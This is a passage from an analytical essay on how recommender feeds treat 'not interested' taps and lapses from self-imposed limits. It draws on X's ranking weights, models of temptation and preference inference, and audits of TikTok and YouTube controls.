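If the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap rises to 0.4 percent, the last term becomes 0.173 and the score falls to −0.023. An increase of only three tenths of a percentage point thus turns the score from positive to negative, which counts against showing the clip. The score crosses zero at about 0.35 percent, or one tap for every 288 times the viewer sees such a clip.

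If the model also predicts that the viewer will watch for 30 seconds, the clip gains 0.12, and the score at 0.4 percent goes back up to 0.097. The viewer would now have to tap on about one clip in 160 to bring the score down to zero.

The clip remains a candidate even if its total is negative. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X squeezes negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, where those posts rank below all others but keep their order among themselves. A clip in that band has little chance of appearing, because a few thousand candidates compete for 50 places. But a night of watching betting clips could raise its predicted likes and watching time enough to lift it out of the band. A muted word would have removed the clip regardless of what the viewer watched.

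The tap can also take a few minutes to have any effect. X can store a batch of scored posts for 180 seconds and reuse them without rescoring them when the user refreshes, if at least 500 posts are available. A user who taps "not interested" and immediately refreshes may therefore see posts that X ranked before the tap.

### People who rarely press the button

Even a weight of −43.2 protects a viewer only to the extent that the model predicts they will use the button. Suppose two people are equally keen to avoid betting clips, but one taps "not interested" on one in every 100 such clips and the other on one in every 2,000. If the model predicts both habits correctly and gives the clip the same 0.15 for likes and replies as before, the first person's penalty is 0.432 and the clip scores −0.282. The second person's penalty is 0.022, and the clip scores 0.128.

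X chose large weights partly to compensate for how rarely people take these actions. This works for the average user, but everyone gets the same weight, so it can't compensate for differences between users, most of whom hardly ever press the button.

The model can make up for some of the feedback a quiet user doesn't give. Antipov reports another comment in the code, according to which a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. If many similar people reject a scam, the quiet user benefits without tapping anything. This seems less useful for a self-imposed limit, because the people whose viewing most resembles that of someone who keeps lapsing into betting clips may well be contented betting fans, who have no reason to reject them.

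Timing is also a problem, and I think it matters more than the size of the weight. The viewer set the limit for exactly the moments when they wouldn't press "not interested", but the formula's penalty depends on how likely they are to press it on this clip now. On Thursday night, in the middle of a lapse, they probably won't, and a model that predicted this more accurately would apply an even smaller penalty.

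Antipov reports that X counts a negative action, such as a mute, for ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed. If someone opens a betting post from a friend's link and mutes its author, the mute would still filter out that author's posts but might do little to lower the scores of similar accounts.

### Rejections as training examples

Platforms have used negative feedback in ranking for years. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this because users could improve their feeds by spending some time teaching the algorithm what they didn't want. Whether this works depends on how the platform uses their feedback to train its model.

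X trains its model to predict the tap, and its scoring formula penalizes items likely to get one. The alternative is to train the model directly not to recommend the rejected item, which removes the need for a separate penalty.

Wang, Halpern and colleagues at Google took the second approach in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (2023). A sequential recommender predicts what a user will want next from the order of their past actions. Such models mostly train on what people went on to choose, and often leave rejections out of the training objective. The Google team worked on the stage that gathers candidates, before ranking, and added what they called a "not-to-recommend" loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. In simplified form, theirs is

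Loss = − Σ r × log p(chosen item) − Σ w × log(1 − p(rejected item))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an item, given the user's history, and r and w set how much each event counts. The first sum shrinks as the model gives more probability to items that users chose, and the second shrinks as it gives less to items they rejected, either explicitly, with a dislike, or implicitly, such as by skipping. A rejected clip adds 0.69 to the loss (for w = 1) if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01.

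The two sums don't affect scores equally. In a standard model of this type, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, a choice raises the item's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, and a rejection lowers it in proportion to p. If r and w are equal, choosing a clip with a probability of 0.01 raises its score 99 times as much as rejecting it lowers it. This makes sense if the aim is to correct bad recommendations, because a clip the model was unlikely to recommend needs little correction. It is less helpful to the viewer, whose ten long views on Thursday could easily outweigh ten earlier rejections of similar clips. Engineers can raise w to compensate, but they have to decide by how much.

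The team reported that the method worked in live experiments on a large commercial recommender. Measuring how strongly the system responded to a rejection was difficult because people tend to reject clips on topics that their feeds already show them a lot. A user who has just disliked a betting clip may go on to see more betting than average even if the dislike worked. The researchers therefore simulated the same user taking different actions and compared the resulting recommendations. The new loss made the system more responsive.

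Rejections have since become routine training data, such as the "hate" label in KuaiRecV2 and the four kinds of rejection that X's model predicts. Each label, however, applies to one clip at one moment. A viewer who taps "not interested" on Monday may mean it to apply until further notice, but the log might contain only that rejection and ten long views on Thursday. A system that updates its model on each new block of the log, like the one Zhang and colleagues describe, trains on Monday's tap before Thursday's viewing.

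## How a lapse comes to be read as demand

A recommender can treat the invented viewer's ten betting clips as demand even if nobody decided that it should interpret lapses that way. No large platform seems to have explained publicly how it interprets lapses, and most may not interpret them at all. Researchers have built formal models of people who act against their own wishes, which help show when it is wrong to infer that people want what they watch, and what information could correct the error.

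### Two viewers, nine clips each

Kleinberg and colleagues treat each user as two decision-makers. System 2 plans ahead and knows what the user would like from an evening, while system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. Only system 2's preferences count as the user's real ones. The user watches one item after another, and four quantities determine how the session goes:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants to watch.
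- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead during that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one is worth v − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W because it uses up time and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

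Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It is sophisticated, so it takes the second phase into account and doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. A viewer with q = 0.8 and p = 0.8 watches, on average, five items they want and four they don't, for a utility of 5 − 4 = 1. Another viewer, with q = 0.875 and p = 0.5, averages eight items they want and one they don't, for a utility of 8 − 1 = 7. Both average nine items, so a platform that measures only session length would treat them as equally happy.

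The same problem arises when a platform tests changes to its feed. Suppose it starts with q = 0.8 and no moreishness, so the viewer watches five items and gets a utility of 5. If the platform increases moreishness and changes nothing else, sessions get longer but the viewer's utility falls. At p = 0.5, the viewer watches six items for a utility of 4. When p reaches five-sixths, sessions have doubled to ten items and utility has fallen to zero. Any further increase makes the viewer quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions gives the viewer zero utility.

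Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If the platform improves its content so that v and q rise, engagement and utility rise together. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case some of it is worth having. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at the number of visitors as well as the length of visits, since longer sessions from fewer people are a warning sign.

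### What a limit changes

Kleinberg and colleagues leave self-imposed limits out of these equations, but the model is easy to extend to include them. A viewer with q = 0.8 and p = 0.85 would watch five items they wanted and then 5.67 they didn't, for a utility of −0.67, so they stay away. If a limit reliably ended the session as soon as the value ran out, the same viewer would get a utility of 5 and would visit, giving the platform five views it otherwise wouldn't have had.

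No timer can detect that moment, so real limits are cruder. The table applies several versions to this viewer.

| Arrangement | Average items per visit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| One item in ten is a break reminder | 8.8, including reminders | 1.2 |
| A cap of five items that always holds | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| A limit that comes when the value runs out and holds half the time | 7.8 | 2.2 |
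| The same limit, always holding | 5 | 5 |

The break-reminder row follows the paper in treating a reminder as an item with little value and no pull on system 1. Even reminders this weak are enough to make the app worth opening.

The limit that holds half the time is the most relevant to lapses. When it holds, the viewer watches five items on average and gets a utility of 5. When it fails, they watch 10.7 and would have been slightly better off not watching at all. The evenings when the limit failed look twice as successful if success is measured by session length, so training a recommender to produce more of them would train it to produce lapses.

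The model leaves out any change in its users, and its items come from a fixed mix that does not respond to what the user has just watched. It also covers only how long people stay, so it can't explain why someone would want to remove a subject from the feed.

### When one more clip does harm

In the usual theory of choice, an extra option can't hurt, because anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it. Under that theory, muting a topic would save a little scrolling at most.

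Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, drop the assumption that people choose what benefits them most. They give each item an enrichment value, meaning its long-term benefit to the user, and a temptation value, meaning the instant gratification it offers. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

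The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the viewer can either watch a cooking lesson or go to bed. The lesson has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, so it scores 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. Going to bed has an enrichment of 6 and the same temptation, so it scores 3. The viewer watches the lesson and gains 8 in enrichment.

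Now the feed adds a betting clip with an enrichment of −4 and a temptation of 8. It scores −1 + 6 = 5 and wins, so the viewer ends up with −4 instead of 8. A far more harmful clip would also win if it were tempting enough, such as one with an enrichment of −40 and a temptation of 19. Anwar and colleagues make the general point that adding one recommendation can make the user's outcome arbitrarily worse.

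A hard filter on betting would take the viewer back to the lesson and a gain of 8. Down-weighting might not, because the clip only has to appear once to be chosen. Muting the topic makes sense for the viewer because they would otherwise watch the clips.

Recommending only worthy material can also backfire when the alternative to the feed, such as an online casino, is worse than anything on it. In simulations where the outside options were less enriching and more tempting than the platform's items, recommending by clicks gave users more enrichment than recommending by ratings, because it kept them away from those options.

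### How much should one lapse count?

Breaking a limit is some evidence that the person no longer wants it, and Bayes' rule shows how much under given assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that someone set a limit on betting clips a few weeks ago. There is an 80 percent chance that they still want it and a 20 percent chance that they have changed their mind without changing the setting. On a given evening, they break the limit with probability 0.3 if they still want it and 0.7 if they don't. Breaking it is a lapse only if they still want it, but the system records the same views either way.

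The starting odds that they still want the limit are 4 to 1. Each evening on which they break it multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, or three-sevenths:

Odds after one such evening = 4 × 3/7 ≈ 1.71, or 63 percent

A viewer who has broken a limit once probably still wants it. The probability falls to 42 percent after two breaks in a row, 24 percent after three, and about 5 percent after five. A system that still enforced the limit after five breaks would very likely be enforcing one the viewer had dropped.

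Each evening the viewer keeps to the limit multiplies the odds by seven-thirds, which offsets one broken evening. Three broken evenings and three kept ones therefore leave the estimate at 80 percent, where it started. But limits on access often leave no record when people keep to them, so the estimate may rest on the overrides alone. For the viewer who kept to an eleven o'clock cutoff on 27 nights and overrode it on three, the overrides alone would lower the estimate to 24 percent. Counting all 30 nights would make it almost certain that they still wanted the cutoff.

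The calculation also treats each evening as separate evidence. Five lapses in one miserable week probably share a cause, so they should count for less than five lapses spread over several months.

An ordinary engagement predictor estimates how likely a viewer is to watch for a long time, but it does not separately estimate whether the viewer still wants the limit they set.

### How the loop makes lapses likelier

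The figure of 0.3 depends partly on what the feed shows. Suppose each betting clip has a 5 percent chance of drawing in a viewer who is trying to avoid them. If seven appear in an evening, the chance that at least one draws the viewer in is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent.

One evening the viewer lapses, watching one of the seven clips and several more to the end. The system logs the long views, raises its predictions for betting clips and lets more of them through. The next evening the viewer sees ten instead of seven, and their chance of a lapse is 40 percent. Another lapse adds more long views. At 14 clips an evening the chance is 51 percent, at 18 it is 60 percent, and at 24 it is 71 percent.

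The viewer's self-control is unchanged, since each clip still has a 5 percent chance of leading them to break the limit. But they now break it about as often as someone who no longer wants it, so a lapse is almost no evidence of whether they still want the limit.

Suppose the probability of a lapse for a viewer who still wants the limit rises over five evenings from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. For simplicity, the probability for a viewer who no longer wants it stays at 0.7. After five broken evenings, Bayes' rule gives a 37 percent chance that the viewer still wants the limit. The fifth evening doesn't change this figure, because by then a lapse is equally likely in either case. If the first probability were kept at 0.3 throughout, the result would be 5 percent, because the feed's effect would be counted as a change of mind.

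The evidence for the earlier steps in this loop comes from company descriptions and the TikTok audit. The step from more clips to more lapses is an inference that seems likely, but nobody appears to have published an experiment testing it on people trying to keep to a limit.

Simulation offers some support. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose choices mixed habit with planning, and paired them with a recommender that adapted to what they accepted. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender maximized engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform, and a balance between these two outcomes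 rarely emerged.

Livella and colleagues chose the rewards themselves, as well as the odds that a short session would turn into a long one (50 percent in their example). The simulation therefore shows that the loop can trap users of a certain kind, but not how many real people are like them.

The loop needn't run forever. The viewer may get bored, or tap "not interested" often enough to counteract it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, it would end when the viewer decided the app was no longer worth opening.

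### Reading a detour

If people give in to temptation in regular ways, a system could look for the pattern. But the standard methods for inferring preferences from choices treat mistakes as random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that these methods can infer the wrong preferences when mistakes are systematic. For example, if someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model could predict their smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

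Evans and colleagues represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, a mathematical form of present bias. A reward at a delay of d gets the weight

1/(1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply its value falls with delay. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person switches and takes the $100.

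The test case is a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store just before she gets there, and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Her route therefore suggests that she meant to eat at the cafe and didn't foresee the temptation, which makes her a naive agent. Beth, a sophisticated agent, foresees that she would give in on Alice's route and takes a longer one that avoids the donut store.

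A list of meals would show only that Alice had donuts and Beth ate at the cafe. The evidence that they may have wanted the same lunch is in their routes, especially the extra distance Beth was willing to walk.

The algorithm considers many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs about which shops are open, discount rate and amount of randomness. Some do not discount at all, some are naive and some are sophisticated. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those more likely to have taken the observed route. Given two trips that ended at the donut store and one that ended at the cafe, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe trip only as noise.

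Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent of them thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is indistinguishable from an even split. It suggests that people don't simply assume that someone likes best whatever they choose most often, but it only weakly supports the algorithm's answer.

Two other experiments are more relevant to limits. In one, 120 people had already seen the walker favor the cafe on earlier trips. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the other, people saw a single route with no history. Explanations based on temptation did worse than those based on ordinary preferences or mistaken beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer donut store was open. Observers apparently favored temptation as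 the explanation only when they knew where the walker had been heading. A self-imposed limit could give a recommender similar background knowledge.

A viewer of a feed might also take a detour, opening the cooking course from a bookmark every time to avoid the main feed. The platform could log that route, but a model trained only on which videos people finish would not use it. Real feeds are also far harder to model than a map with four places to eat, and Evans and colleagues present their work as a first step.

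### Why more data don't settle it

Two mathematical results suggest that even years of viewing history would not let a platform work out which views were lapses.

One example comes from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. In the example, a person can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, then exercise, which has a reward of −16, and then enjoy a benefit of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3.

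Before the person buys a gym membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A naive person buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys. A resolute person, who sticks to the original plan, buys and exercises. All three value fitness equally, but the sophisticated person behaves just like someone who doesn't care about fitness at all.

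Skalse and Abate prove that this type of ambiguity is very general. Even unlimited observations of a person who discounts hyperbolically don't determine their preferences well enough to work out what they would do if they discounted consistently. A recommender would need that information to serve the viewer's plans rather than their impulses.

The other result is more general because it doesn't depend on any particular theory of temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide behavior into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both. But for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The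 proof is simple, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior.

Here are four accounts of the viewer's history, all of which fit it perfectly:

- The viewer wants whatever they are watching at each moment, and always gets it.
- The viewer hates whatever they are watching at each moment, and reliably picks the worst option.
- The viewer wants nothing and acts by reflex.
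- The viewer wants to avoid betting clips, usually manages to, and gives in when tired.

More history wouldn't help to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the problem remains.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Here that makes matters worse, because the first three accounts are among the simplest available. Each adds almost nothing to a bare description of the behavior, while the fourth has to specify how tiredness affects the viewer, how strong the temptation is and when the viewer gives in. Simplicity also can't rule out the fourth's mirror image, in which all the viewer's wants and biases are reversed.

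The first account is pure revealed preference, and the data don't favor it over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. This is less hopeless than it sounds, because people make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree.

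Their paper also mentions a feedback loop in which a system may show people manipulative ads, record that they buy the product, and infer that they really like it. Unless someone adds an assumption about pressure, the system treats behavior under pressure as evidence like any other.

### What a limit can add

In the Kleinberg model, a limit could help the platform distinguish between two viewers who each watch nine items but want different numbers of them. If the viewer who wants only five sets a limit of five, the four extra items imply that p/(1 − p) is 4, so p is 0.8. If the viewer who wants eight sets a limit of eight, the one extra item implies that p is 0.5.

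Kleinberg and colleagues similarly propose comparing the time people say they want to spend on a platform with the time they do spend. They also suggest tracking how many people choose to add break reminders. If that number rises while a platform is optimizing for engagement, the platform can infer that its gains are leaving users worse off.

The subtraction works only if the limit matches how much the viewer wants to watch. Silverman and colleagues found that most of the TikTok users they studied chose limits well above their normal use. A platform that took those limits literally would conclude that its content was not moreish at all.

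A limit can also be informative because it costs something. Suppose the gym in Skalse and Abate's example adds a fee of 2 for members who turn up and leave without exercising. The sophisticated person would now lose 2 by going home but only 1, on balance, by exercising, so they will exercise. They know this in advance, so the membership is worth buying after all. Someone who doesn't care about fitness still has no reason to buy it. Offering this commitment device therefore distinguishes two people who behaved identically without it.

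Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to all of this, because setting a limit is also behavior. A limit followed by a lapse fits someone who wants to avoid betting clips but sometimes gives in as well as it fits someone who loves them but sometimes sets limits out of guilt. To prefer the first reading, we have to assume that choices people make in advance, away from temptation, are a better guide to what they want than choices they make in the moment. Most people would probably accept this for betting clips at midnight, but whether advance choices should take priority in general is a harder question, and viewing data can't answer it.

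Anwar and colleagues instead assume that people give enrichment at least as much weight when they rate an item as when they choose it, because rating involves more thought. A platform could then compare ratings with choices to estimate temptation. The assumption is plausible, but their tests don't check it. In their simulation based on MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings, they assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings, and they had to simulate the clicks.

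Agarwal and colleagues study when users return. They assume that a session driven by impulse briefly raises the chance that the user will return, while a useful session raises it for longer. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, they prove that return times are enough to separate impulse from utility. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof depends on the assumption that the effect of impulse fades sooner.

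Agarwal and colleagues' method treats a user's steady returns as evidence of utility, which is doubtful for people who keep lapsing. In a 2020 phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues found habits that lasted for weeks. If betting clips build such a habit too, a viewer's habitual returns would look like evidence of utility. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behavior, and they tested the method only on synthetic data.

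Without setting a limit, a viewer could try to get the information across by refusing items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who try to teach an engagement-maximizing algorithm this way. In its model, system 2 decides whether to start an item, system 1 decides how long to stay, and the algorithm updates its estimate of what kind of user this is after each response. Suppose tempting items hold a viewer for ten minutes and rewarding ones for four. The viewer has to refuse more than 60 percent of the tempting items before the algorithm can expect more viewing time from the rewarding ones. With each refusal, the viewer also gives up whatever enjoyment the item offered.

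Only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile. The rest go along with what the algorithm recommends, which serves its objective over theirs. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that does nothing for the user, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look. A "not interested" tap could be such a signal.

Even so, the users in Shirali's model can commit to a pattern of refusals and keep to it. A viewer who lapses breaks the pattern and signals the opposite of what they meant to. The burden on them is presumably heavier than in the model. A limit could spare them some of it, since they have to set it only once, but only if the algorithm receives it. The 30-minute cap in the phone's settings requires some effort and giving up some enjoyment, as a good signal should, but the video app probably never receives it.

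## Whether "not interested" and similar controls last

Pressing "not interested" helps much with lapses only if it still has an effect after the user watches the topic again. The main evidence on this is the TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. Older studies of YouTube and Kuaishou measured how much a rejection changes a feed and how often people make one.

### Three phases of 200 videos

Kaplan and colleagues used TikTok's Android app on simulated phones. Earlier audits had mostly used the website, which until recently lacked many of the app's features. The team ran the experiment five times for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting). Every run had three phases of 200 videos.

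The build-up phase gave an account an interest in one topic. Betting and cooking each reached 89 of the 200 videos, and fitness reached 76. Accounts that skipped everything still got 17 cooking videos but only three each on fitness and betting, so of the three topics, only cooking is common on TikTok anyway.

For the rejection phase, the researchers made four copies of the account by recording the messages the app had sent to TikTok's servers and sending matching ones from new accounts. Two copies then skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "not interested".

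In the return phase, one account from each pair watched the topic again without rejecting it, while its twin carried on as before.

A smaller test on cooking had already shown that skipping videos and pressing "not interested" each reduce a topic's share of the feed as long as the user keeps doing it. The test used two accounts and 400 videos for each behavior. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for those that skipped it and 4.75 percent for those that pressed "not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from cooking's share of the feed for an account with no history.

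The full runs were less tidy. The table counts the runs, out of five, in which each result was statistically significant.

| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping | Feed relapsed after skipping | Feed relapsed after pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Sports betting | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The "not interested" button worked better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs, even though the accounts using it had watched every video they rejected. Pressing the button after watching a video therefore seems to more than offset the view, which is encouraging for anyone who watches a betting clip and regrets it.

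Feeds relapsed in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of the 15 after pressing the button. If the two methods were equally good at preventing relapse and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7 percent of the time. The button probably prevents relapse better, but 15 runs per method are too few to be sure, and the differences between topics rest on only five runs each.

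The researchers also defined relapse strictly, requiring significance at the 99 percent level. If the account that kept rejecting cooking got ten cooking videos out of 200, its twin would need about 25 to count as a relapse. The topic may therefore have come back a little in some of the runs recorded as having no relapse.

### Watching again or just stopping

Some press reports describe the result differently. *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, from Northeastern Global News at the researchers' own university, opens by warning that rejected topics may return within minutes once users stop pressing the button, and mentions only further down that the accounts were watching the videos. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja* ("TikTok's 'Not interested' button can fail within minutes") likewise says the videos return as soon as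 the user stops marking them. The paper's abstract is easy to read this way, because it says that topics return once accounts "cease to indicate disinterest".

But in the experiment, the accounts that had been skipping videos on the topic began to watch all of them, and the accounts that had been pressing the button went on watching without pressing it. The experiment didn't test what happens when someone rejects betting clips for a week and then scrolls past them without pressing the button. It is still unknown whether the button's effect wears off by itself on TikTok.

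Resumed watching is the more relevant test for lapses, but the word "relapse" can make the result sound worse than it is. Any feed that responds to viewing should show more cooking videos to an account that watches them than to a matching account that still rejects them. The automated accounts had no self-imposed limits and couldn't change their minds, so the experiment can't show whether TikTok treats a lapse differently from a user's decision to lift a limit.

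It also can't show how much protection the earlier rejections gave. To measure that, the team would have needed to compare an account that rejected cooking and then resumed watching it with one that watched it throughout. The fifteen runs included no accounts that kept watching, although the small cooking test did.

The button may have prevented some relapses by leaving less to watch. An account can resume watching a topic only if videos on it appear in the feed, and the accounts that pressed the button usually entered the return phase with fewer of them. Kaplan and colleagues limited the rejection phase to 200 videos partly because a longer one might have removed the topic altogether. Scarcity could also explain why relapse was lowest for betting, since TikTok shows new accounts few betting videos and restricts gambling content.

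In the return phase, the automated accounts only scrolled the main feed. A person who lapses can also search for betting clips or follow a link from a friend, so the experiment may understate how quickly the topic would return for someone who searches for it.

### From automated accounts to people

Few people would reject a topic as consistently as the automated accounts did. But someone who gives up betting clips may also take up a new interest, which the accounts never did, and that could push the old topic out faster. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would see the same rates of relapse.

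The Washington Post analyzed the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos. As The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) explains, the Post counted how many videos on a topic each user got in the 50 before and the 50 after a given video, separately for videos the user skipped and those they watched almost to the end. On average, undoing the effect of one watched video took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health.

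At those rates, a viewer who watched ten clips during a lapse would need to skip 13 to undo the effect, or 22 if the clips were about mental health. That is inconvenient, but a viewer who can manage the skipping could recover. The figures are rough because the users chose what to watch. Someone who watches a video on ADHD to the end may also be searching for the subject or liking other videos about it, and the Post's method would attribute the whole change to the view. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the system works.

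Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggests that mental health may be hard to remove because it is a topic "that a user only wants to engage with sometimes". A topic that someone keeps lapsing into would show a similar pattern of on-and-off engagement.

Several users in that article had tried to get rid of such videos. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, stopped using the app for a while because videos about her symptoms were making them worse. She said pressing "not interested" no longer seemed to work. In *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025), 14 TikTok users describe unwanted content they struggled to control. Kaplan and colleagues consider such complaints consistent with their own results, because a reduction can be statistically clear and still be smaller than a person hoped for. In their cooking test,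 skipping reduced cooking videos by almost half, but about one video in six was still about cooking.

A study of 9.2 million recommendations donated by 347 TikTok users found that following an account made a user significantly more likely to see its videos, but scrolling past a video faster did not appear to matter as much (University of Washington, 2024). People who skip quickly to teach the feed what they dislike may therefore be wasting some of their effort.

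Findings from audits of TikTok also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments more than three years later and found that the influence of different user actions had changed considerably. Their results also depended on choices such as which topics they used and how they measured personalization. The records they obtained from TikTok under European privacy law suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of their automated accounts' likes and follows. In the 2026 experiment, "not interested" clearly had an effect, so TikTok wasn't ignoring it, but it could have given automated presses less weight than a person's.

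Users may not all have the same control. In a lawsuit, New York accuses TikTok of giving thousands of users a non-working version of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations (Novak Jones, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, 2026). TikTok disputes the allegations (Tech Times UK, *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests*, 2026). The case concerns a different tool from "not interested", but if the allegation is true, an audit with a handful of accounts could find that a control works and miss the people for whom it does nothing.

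### A verdict on one video

Pressing "not interested" applies to a single video, so TikTok has to guess what the user objected to. With a betting clip, it could be the gambling, the sport, the presenter or seeing five such clips in a row. The button doesn't ban a topic, so an occasional betting clip afterward doesn't mean it failed.

TikTok also has sliders for how often certain topics appear, but TikTok (2025) says these "won't eliminate any topics entirely". The sliders covered 12 topics in late 2025, and mental health wasn't one of them. Keyword filters are closer to what a viewer avoiding betting would want, because they restrict any content containing a chosen word and stay in force until the viewer removes them.

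Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the TikTok researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as described violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. But TikTok promises only to "limit" such content, and the button did so while the automated accounts kept pressing it. The stronger complaint is that users could reasonably expect the limit to remain after their next lapse, and TikTok's wording doesn't make clear whether it will.

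### Mozilla's volunteers

Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, had run a similar test of YouTube's controls four years earlier. Its study, *Does this button work?*, recruited 22,722 volunteers. The data covered more than 567 million recommendations from December 2021 to June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022).

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the study, describes an experiment in which volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history, depending on the group. For a control group, it sent nothing.

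People tend to reject what their feeds already show them a lot, which was a problem for Google's researchers. Mozilla's control group avoids this problem because everyone in the comparison had pressed the same button, and only the signal it sent differed.

Research assistants then judged about 40,000 pairs, each with a rejected video and a later recommendation, and marked the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent. A dislike prevented 12 percent and "not interested" prevented 11 percent.

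Mozilla also checked whether the controls' effect faded, by comparing recommendations made within a week of the rejection, within four weeks, and later. It found no significant change in how well the controls worked, so the small effect of "not interested" seems to have lasted. Bad recommendations became rarer overall over time. Mozilla suggests this was because popular videos changed or because YouTube gradually lowers its estimate of an interest that a user doesn't act on.

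The volunteers' impressions were more pessimistic. One said of unwanted videos that "eventually it always comes back". The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrettable recommendations, so they were probably unhappier with YouTube than most people. Tubefilter (2022) makes this point and adds that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the size of the effect might differ among ordinary users.

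YouTube replied that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls. In a statement quoted by Deccan Herald, YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since this could create echo chambers. Mezha.Media reports that she objected to Mozilla's idea of similarity, saying that "not interested" removes one particular video and "don't recommend channel" blocks one channel. On this view, the controls have not failed if YouTube recommends a second horror compilation after the user has rejected the first.

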